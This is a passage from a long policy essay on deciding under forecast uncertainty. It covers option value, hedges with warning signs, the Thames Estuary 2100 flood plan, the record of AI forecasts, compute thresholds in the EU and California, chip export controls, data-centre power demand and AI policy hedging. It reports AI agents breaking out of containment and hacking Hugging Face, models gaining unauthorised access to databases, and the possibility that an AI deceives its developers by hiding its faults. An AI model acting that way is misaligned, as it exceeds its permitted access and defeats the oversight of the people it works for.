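If delay adds damage of 10, waiting costs 0.5 × (40 + 10) = 25 and is the cheapest choice. If delay adds 50, waiting costs 45, and the government should act now. Waiting beats acting now only if

$$d < \frac{C(1-p)}{p},$$

which is 40 in this example. If the threat were 80 percent likely, the limit would fall to 10, because the government would then probably have to pay for protection anyway. Delay was expensive in the case of the ozone layer because the chemicals stay in the air for so long.

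### What waiting is worth

When delay adds only 10, waiting costs 15 less than immediate protection, even though immediate protection would pass an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits because it spends 40 to save 50 on average. Waiting saves money by keeping the choice open until the government knows more. Economists call this benefit option value.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the idea for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A developer can put off building in a valley but can't restore the valley after building. People may later learn that the valley is worth more wild than they thought, and that possibility is an extra reason to leave it alone for now, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

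The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that the argument holds only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance of learning more. Waiting doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn. For example, nobody systematically monitored the health of British asbestos workers.

Economists have used "option value" for two different quantities. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, for someone who has already held off, from the net value of holding off. Both are easy to calculate for the example:

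| | Delay adds 10 | Delay adds 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting now | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of waiting and learning nothing | 45 | 50 |
| Cost of waiting and learning the truth | 25 | 45 |
| Value of learning | 20 | 5 |
| Net gain from waiting | 15 | −5 |

A government that waits and learns nothing must still choose without knowing whether the forecast is right. Its best choice is then to protect late if delay adds 10, and never to protect if delay adds 50. In the right-hand column, learning the truth is worth 5 but waiting loses 10, so the government should act now. Showing that more research would be useful is therefore not enough to justify waiting for it.

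### When neither mistake can be undone

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours leaving the valley alone, but it doesn't favour inaction in general. A government can't recover the money it spends on a sea wall, but if it leaves the coast unprotected, people may die or lose homes that can't be replaced. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as may the loss of its benefits. It gives the example of fishing fleets, whose owners can't easily convert equipment that has only one use. When both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses, neither is the right choice by default, and officials have to compare the sizes of the losses.

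How much of the money the government could recover can matter as much as the probability of the threat. If it could recover all 40 on learning that the threat was imaginary, acting now would cost 20 on average, which is less than the average cost of waiting even when delay adds only 10. When delay adds 10, acting now is better as long as the government can recover more than three-quarters of the 40.

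### A hedge and a warning sign

Now suppose that delay adds 50, but the government can reduce this to 10 by spending 8 today. It might buy land for a sea wall, train engineers or finish the designs. Such a measure is a hedge, because it limits the loss if the forecast behind the main policy is wrong. The average cost is

$$8 + 0.5 \times (40 + 10) = 33.$$

This is cheaper than acting now (40), waiting without a hedge (45) or never acting (50). The hedge would be worth buying at any price up to 15, where waiting with the hedge would cost as much as acting now.

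So far the government has always discovered a real threat in time. Let $m$ be the chance that it misses one, so that it never builds the protection and suffers the full damage of 100. The average cost of the hedge becomes

$$8 + 0.5\,[\,50(1-m) + 100m\,] = 33 + 25m.$$

The hedge now beats acting immediately only if $m$ is below 28 percent. A warning sign can fail because nobody measures the right thing or because officials see it and do nothing, and the damage is the same in both cases.

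The sign may also go off when there is no threat. If it does so with probability $f$, the government wastes 40 on protection in those cases, which adds $20f$ to the average. The hedge is then better only if

$$25m + 20f < 7.$$

If the warning sign gives a false alarm one time in five, the government can tolerate missing only 12 percent of real threats. Making the sign more sensitive usually means fewer misses but more false alarms, so officials can't fix both problems just by reacting sooner.

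### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why the evidence so often comes too late. When a technology is new, a government can easily change the technology's course but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Farmers and producers likewise already depended on the American ethanol mandate by the time its main forecast had failed.

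Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. He later listed features that make a technology hard to correct, including large units, long construction times, high capital costs and the need for special infrastructure. The Washington State reactors were large, slow to build and very expensive, whereas a programme to insulate houses can stop after any house.

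Being able to correct a mistake can be worth a higher price. Suppose the government could buy protection for 50 instead of 40, but get 40 back if the threat proved imaginary. If the threat is as likely to be real as imaginary, the government would pay 50 half the time and 10 half the time. The average is 30, which is less than the 40 it would pay for the nonrefundable protection.

The advice has limits. Some protection, such as a flood barrier, has to be built whole to work. Companies may also refuse to invest if a government can easily reverse the policy they depend on. And a decision that is hard to reverse sometimes turns out well, as France's decision to build nuclear reactors did.

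### Choosing without agreed odds

In practice people rarely agree that a threat has a 50 percent chance of being real. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a method for such cases in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Robust decision making, as they and others developed it, looks for a choice that does reasonably well across many possible futures. It usually goes as follows:

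1. The people involved agree on what they want to achieve, what they could do and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each option against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions under which a promising option does badly.
4. They revise the option to cope with those conditions, often by adding a hedge, and test it again.
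5. Decision-makers compare what is left and judge whether the remaining weaknesses matter.

Analysts often compare options by regret, the extra cost of a choice compared with the best one in hindsight. The table shows the regret for each option in the example when delay adds 50:

| Option | Threat is imaginary | Threat is real and the sign works | Threat is real and the sign fails |
|---|---|---|---|
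| Never act | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Act now | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for proof | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Hedge, then wait for proof | 8 | 18 | 68 |

If the sign always works, the hedge looks very robust, because its worst regret is 18, compared with 40 for acting now. But if analysts include the possibility that the sign fails, the hedge has the highest regret in the table, and acting now has the lowest maximum. Analysts have to judge how likely a failure is, because ignoring it treats it as impossible, and comparing only the worst cases gives it as much weight as any other outcome.

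This is the main objection to robust decision making, and I think its supporters can answer only part of it. They can say that people using the method judge likelihoods later, when the question is easier. With a reliable sign, the hedge has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of a real threat is between 20 and 64 percent. Two ministers who put that chance at 30 and 60 percent can therefore agree on what to do without settling their argument, but ministers who put it at 10 and 90 percent still can't.

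### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Governments can also plan a sequence of measures and decide in advance what would make them move from one to the next. In this approach, called adaptive pathways, planners first identify the conditions under which the present defences would stop working. They do the same for each possible replacement, which shows how the measures could follow one another. They use projections to estimate when those conditions will arrive, then subtract the time needed to design and build a replacement to find the latest date for choosing it. They then watch for change and move the dates or switch to another sequence if necessary.

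Thames Estuary 2100 is an early example. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan with its partners in 2012. The plan centres on the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in east London that close against storm tides. The Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century, from upgrading the barrier to building a new one downstream. The Agency expects the present barrier to stop giving enough protection in 2070. Because design and construction take many years, it intends to choose an option by 2040.

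The plan sets the eventual height of each wall but lets the dates for reaching it change. It also allows for building in stages. The Agency expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120, but current projections don't justify the cost. It therefore plans to add the locks and extra gates later, to whichever barrier is then in use.

The Agency reviews ten indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. A trigger is an event chosen in advance to start or change a policy, and one of the clearest is how often the barrier closes. Crews would have too little time to maintain the barrier if it closed more than 50 times a year on average. Raising the walls upstream lets the Agency leave the gates open for higher tides, so the barrier closes less often.

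The number of closures is a noisy signal. The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), reports that the barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, but only three years up to mid-2020 had more than ten closures. A rule based on a single year would have triggered action in 2014. The review found no statistically significant rise in closures, so waiting for one could have meant acting too late. The Agency instead uses projected tide levels to estimate when average annual closures will reach 50. The plan still depends on forecasts, but officials revise them regularly.

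### What the reviews changed

The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, and 3.6 between 1990 and 2018. After the 2021 review, the Agency planned for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest scenario in the official British projections. That averages more than 10 millimetres a year, so the plan assumes that the rise will speed up a great deal. But the Agency also found that its estimate of present storm tides had been too high. That correction alone could have allowed a later deadline for walls downstream.

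The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the revised dates:

| Step | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future of the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

In 2012 the Agency favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options looked much closer, so the Agency kept them all open. If it had made an irrevocable choice in 2012, it could not have acted on this later assessment.

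The Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported a more urgent problem that month: senior Agency officials had told ministers that London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected. It also reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, counts more than 221 closures since 1982, or about five a year, so 50 a year would be roughly a tenfold increase in under a decade.

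A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. If it did, the Agency would have to decide between 2020 and 2030 to have it ready between 2050 and 2060, and a decision in 2040 would come ten to twenty years too late. Thirty years is the upper estimate, but it is plausible, since the present barrier began operating in 1982, 29 years after the flood that led to it. If a replacement took 20 years, the deadline would fall between 2030 and 2040. The Agency has said that its preparations could lead to a decision before 2040, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*.

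A fixed plan would probably have been worse, because it would have had the same wrong dates and no regular reviews to correct them. But a review helps only if there is still time to build.

### Ignored triggers and the price of flexibility

Someone also needs the power and money to act when a trigger is reached. The Agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's more than 3,000 fixed flood defences, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 law lets the Agency do the work itself if an owner fails to, and recover the cost. Elsewhere on the estuary, it has no express power to force owners to maintain their defences. PreventionWeb notes that it is also unclear how the Agency will pay for the plan. The Dutch government, by contrast, has put its flood programme into law, with agreed yearly funding.

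Keeping options open costs money too. Until the Environment Agency chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, in an area where demand for land is very high. It is considering sites within 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend, as well as marshes that could store floodwater. The Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the whole plan will cost £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, about 50 percent more than it estimated in 2012. Inflation and faster deterioration of the defences explain part of the increase, so flexibility doesn't account for all of it. The officials in the Financial Times report expected a new barrier alone to cost at least £20 billion.

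The Agency says that four of its seven options have very similar balances of costs and benefits. That is a reason not to rule any out, but it also weakens the case for paying to keep all four available. If they are about equally good, choosing the wrong one would do little harm, and the Agency could choose early and release the land it didn't need. Waiting is worthwhile only if new evidence, for example about how fast the sea is rising, is likely to show that one option is clearly better while there is still time to build it.

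## How have AI forecasts fared, and which decisions rest on them?

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July of that year. In 2016, one of the field's pioneers wanted hospitals to stop training radiologists, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Several current decisions depend on forecasts about AI. Lawmakers regulate AI models according to how much computation was used to train them, the United States restricts exports of AI chips, and utilities are building for data centres that may never open.

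### Too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier contests. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the chance each group gave to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
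|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four misses are closer to one large error than to four, because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in AI models. The participants did not underrate new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

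Earlier forecasts of MATH scores had also been too low. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts that put the best score at about 13 percent in mid-2022 and 52 percent in mid-2025. A Google model scored 50 percent in June 2022, three years early.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Even a forecaster who correctly measured the earlier trend and extended it would have predicted too little progress. Epoch links the change to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

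None of these forecasts covered more than about four years, so they are not long-range. But errors this large over such short periods are a reason to distrust any confident claim about AI ten years from now.

### Too fast

AI's founders expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped create the field, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person could within twenty years.

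Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026. In 2025, American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places, and Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

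That defence is partly fair, since software now reads many kinds of scan well. But Hinton had used a forecast about reading images to give advice about a whole profession. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis, and cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more of them. Hospitals were lucky to ignore the advice, because a new radiologist needs about five years of training after medical school, so a shortage would have taken years to fix.

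It is too early to call *AI 2027* a failure, since its main dates had still not arrived in December 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and far surpasses people at every intellectual task by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's own median estimate was already 2028 at publication, and in November 2025 he moved it to around 2030. Critics treated this revision as an admission of error, but a revised forecast can be wrong too. A fairer complaint is that the title names a year earlier than Kokotajlo's best guess, and many readers took that year as the forecast.

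### Laws that count calculations

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training an AI model above which legal duties apply. For most language models, a rough formula gives the number of operations in the main training run:

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active at any one time, and $D$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

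The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$. DeepSeek-V3 fell below both thresholds, although it competed with leading American models when it came out.

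Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while a model's abilities become clear only later. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, state officials reviewing the law's definitions must consider whether developers can tell early on that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. But compute is a useful measure only if the forecast that it will continue to track capability is correct.

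In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on it, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that were more capable than any before them, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in training methods, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

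SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic, because the law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" allows for some larger models. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's biggest models exceeded the threshold. Developers must also count the compute used for reinforcement learning and later modifications, so they cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

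California's law has a different gap. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers above the compute line must publish a high-level report. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a report on each model they release and a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model below the line is not a "frontier model" under the law, so the duties that apply to individual frontier models do not cover it. If all of a company's models stay below the line, the law does not cover the company at all, however capable the models are and however much the company earns.

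A small company could also train its model on the output of a larger one. The AI Act's explanatory text counts the computation used to generate training data, but California's definition does not mention it.

A fixed compute threshold becomes easier to stay under as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If a dangerous ability first requires $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, one such improvement lowers the requirement to California's threshold. Three lower it to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, barely above Europe's. The lower European threshold keeps covering dangerous models for longer, but it also covers more models that are no longer remarkable.

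The same problem affects proposals for an international agreement under which inspectors would monitor large computing clusters. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows yet.

California planned for its definition to go out of date. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature would have to adopt them. In November 2026 the state government also recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

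The law's other main threshold concerns harm. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law therefore did not require a report of this striking incident, even though it was intended to collect early evidence of danger.

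### Chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the month before that in certain technologies the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The policy depends on forecasts that advanced AI will matter greatly to military and economic power, that developers will continue to need huge numbers of the best chips, and that China will take many years to make its own.

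The chip limits may have held DeepSeek back, even though its success seemed to refute the second forecast. The company trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original limits, and it might have done more with better ones. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Kaplan likewise regards compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, despite the improvement in training methods.

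The third forecast is harder to judge because the policy affects the outcome. If Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they have a stronger reason to develop their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Huang had an interest in selling more chips, and Nvidia had just taken a $4.5 billion charge on a chip it could no longer freely export to China.

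In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Supporters of such sales also rely on a forecast, because they expect Chinese developers to remain dependent on American technology if they can buy it. A government can relax a mistaken ban within weeks, though customers may not return, but it cannot recall chips it has let a rival buy.

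### Electricity for data centres

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the American electric grid might be powering the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. They believed the internet already used 8 percent of the country's electricity. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that this figure was roughly eight times too high. In 2010 data centres used about 2 percent of the country's electricity, and the total was still far below half when office computers and network equipment were included.

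People who concluded that computing would never strain the grid were also wrong. American data centres used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. In December 2024 the Berkeley laboratory projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, which implies annual growth of between 13 and 27 percent. The gap between the low and high projections, 255 terawatt-hours, equals the output of 29 large reactors running continuously for a year.

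The range is wider for the world and for later dates. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. Its scenarios for 2035 ran from 700 to 1,700. The lowest is below its central forecast for 2030, so the Agency was allowing for the boom to end early. More efficient training could reduce demand, unless companies respond by training more models and selling AI more cheaply to more people.

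Utilities also have to work out which requests for power are real. A developer may apply in several places for a data centre it will build only once, or apply before it has any customers. By late 2025 companies had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new users, mostly data centres, which was more than twice the state's record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts.

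Requiring data centres to pay for the power capacity they request helps show how serious the requests are. In 2025 Ohio's regulators required large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the 17-gigawatt drop may reflect real projects that moved to other states, but a planner who relied on the original requests would have expected more than twice as much demand as the remaining requests implied.

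If the data centres are not built, the loss falls on whoever has promised to pay for the power plants and lines meant to serve them. When electricity demand fell short of forecasts in Washington State in the 1980s, bondholders and electricity customers bore most of the loss. Ohio's terms put much of the risk on the data-centre company for 12 years, but a gas plant or transmission line can last for 40, so ordinary customers could still have to cover the later costs. Even the payments in the first 12 years depend on the company staying solvent.

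Electricity customers elsewhere are already paying for data-centre demand. PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds capacity auctions, which pay power companies for promising to have enough plants available. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to existing and expected data centres.

Building too little would also cause problems, because prices would rise for everyone and old coal plants would run for longer. A surplus of clean power might prove useful, as it did in France, if people bought more electric cars and heat pumps, but a surplus of gas plants would be less welcome.

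### Is AI the new population bomb?

Critics of AI warnings often compare them to the population scare. The Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, to Paul Ehrlich. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The essay describes both men as fatalists who will never admit error, and argues that slowing AI would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. It also compares Yudkowsky's remedies, which include tracking sales of AI chips and destroying rogue data centres by airstrike, to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

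In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology specialist at a Washington think tank, describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that includes the population bomb and peak oil. He accepts only nuclear war as a real threat to human existence, and argues that exaggerated fear will produce rules that stifle economies and hurt the poor most.

Both arguments have historical weak points. The Pessimists Archive essay claims that India and China adopted Ehrlich's ideas, but India's population programme began more than fifteen years before his book, and in China, Song Jian drew on the Club of Rome's computer modelling. Lewis lists only alarms that he believes failed, so he leaves out the warning about the ozone layer. One of his examples may not have been a false alarm. He mocks a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, on the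 grounds that Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

The essay's technical argument is that AI mastered chess because chess has fixed rules and a computer can play itself millions of times, while the real world is much messier. A reader replied that this explains why chess came first but does not show that messier problems are impossible. The reader also doubted that the benefits of greater intelligence run out just above the human level. The reply looks stronger three years later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes striking advances in mathematics and coding, along with models that found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases.

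Yet those advances do not settle the argument about extinction. Ehrlich's side correctly predicted population growth but wrongly predicted famine, and people who correctly forecast AI's abilities could be just as wrong about the consequences. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100. Real incidents can also be misleading. India's food shortage in the mid-1960s, for example, made mass starvation look unavoidable.

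The critics are also right to ask for dates. Yudkowsky once gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Most American children start kindergarten at about five, so these children would start around 2028, but "a fair chance" is too vague to score. Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proved wrong before 2043. However, people can support precautions without forecasting disaster, just as a town can build an embankment without forecasting a flood.

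The comparison is weakest on how each danger would be corrected. When food became scarce, prices rose, farmers had reason to grow more, and governments could see the shortage and respond. Many parents also wanted smaller families. AI companies would have a similar incentive to fix faults that annoy customers, but competition can push them to release a system before they understand it, and a system capable of deceiving its developers might hide its faults. The AI warning also has more support among people who know the technology. Hinton helped invent the methods behind modern AI, whereas Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies. But Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how far such expertise can mislead.

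The remedies also differ. SB 53 requires rich companies to publish documents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and a legislature could repeal it next year, whereas India's officials sterilised poor men who could not refuse. Airstrikes on data centres based on a forecast would be much closer to the Indian case, since they would kill people and could start a war.

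## How should AI policy hedge against forecast error?

Nobody will know for years which AI forecasts were right, so governments need policies that still make sense if AI advances much faster or more slowly than they expect. Incident reporting and outside evaluation are fairly safe choices, because they cost little and are useful either way. A limit on AI progress is harder to judge, since it could prevent a catastrophe or needlessly delay medical cures. Governments also need some powers they may never use, because they could not create them quickly in an emergency.

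### Two views of the speed of change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it each take time. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

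They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a government can encourage software companies to use AI to find flaws in their products before attackers do. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for example by funding research on how criminals actually use AI. They oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that such drastic measures will make things much worse if AI proves ordinary.

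The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disagrees. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), it expects AI to start improving itself in a rapidly accelerating loop within 2 to 10 years, and it argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a hospital sepsis-prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases, the kind of failure that makes hospitals cautious. The AI Futures Project replies that doctors didn't wait for their hospitals, citing a study in which 76 percent had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The users who matter most to its forecast are the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately.

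Predictions of fast and slow change could both be partly right, since AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies while most workplaces change slowly. That would be bad for resilience, because hospitals and water companies may take years to adopt better defences, while criminals can use a new model without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that finds software flaws tends to favour defenders, but defenders only benefit if they use it in time.

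### What both camps accept

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Despite their disagreement, they endorsed several policies:

- Nobody should give current AI systems control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Leading developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should regularly examine their models.
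- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and build enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Governments should watch for companies making very rapid progress in secret, which both camps consider dangerous.

They also supported research on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, but agreed that it should not be the only defence. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good.

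The forecasts in the joint statement have changed faster than the case for its agreed policies, none of which depended on a date. Everyone who signed it thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. A company with this AI would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. That is a narrower ability, so the two forecasts don't directly conflict, but the AI Futures Project expects it to speed up everything else.

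A short calculation shows why people with such different forecasts can support the same measure. Let $p$ be the chance of very rapid progress, $b$ the good a measure does in that case, and $h$ the harm it does if AI proves ordinary. The measure is worth taking if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{h}{b+h}.$$

If disclosure does 19 units of good in the first case and 1 unit of harm in the second, it is worthwhile for anyone who puts $p$ above 5 percent. A long pause that does 100 units of good in the first case and 50 units of harm in the second is worthwhile only if $p$ is above about 33 percent. Someone who puts $p$ at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 70 percent would therefore both support disclosure, but only the second would support the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that drastic restrictions would do much good even if progress were rapid, because they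 expect people to evade them.

### What waiting costs

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear answers.

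*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work.

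METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose lead author had recently thought its timeline too early.

Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. The doomsday equation of 1960 relied on similar compounding and failed because the link between population and growth weakened. The link between better AI and faster AI research could weaken too, for instance if chips run short. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks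 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders cannot check that finding.

Legislation moves much more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Congress had still passed none of the main bills on advanced AI by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

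If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. At METR's central estimate, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years. The equivalent would be about two years if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and four and a half years if it were three times as fast. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, these measures would start after the event they were meant to control. If the event came several years later, the government would have time to hire and train good evaluators.

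### What acting costs

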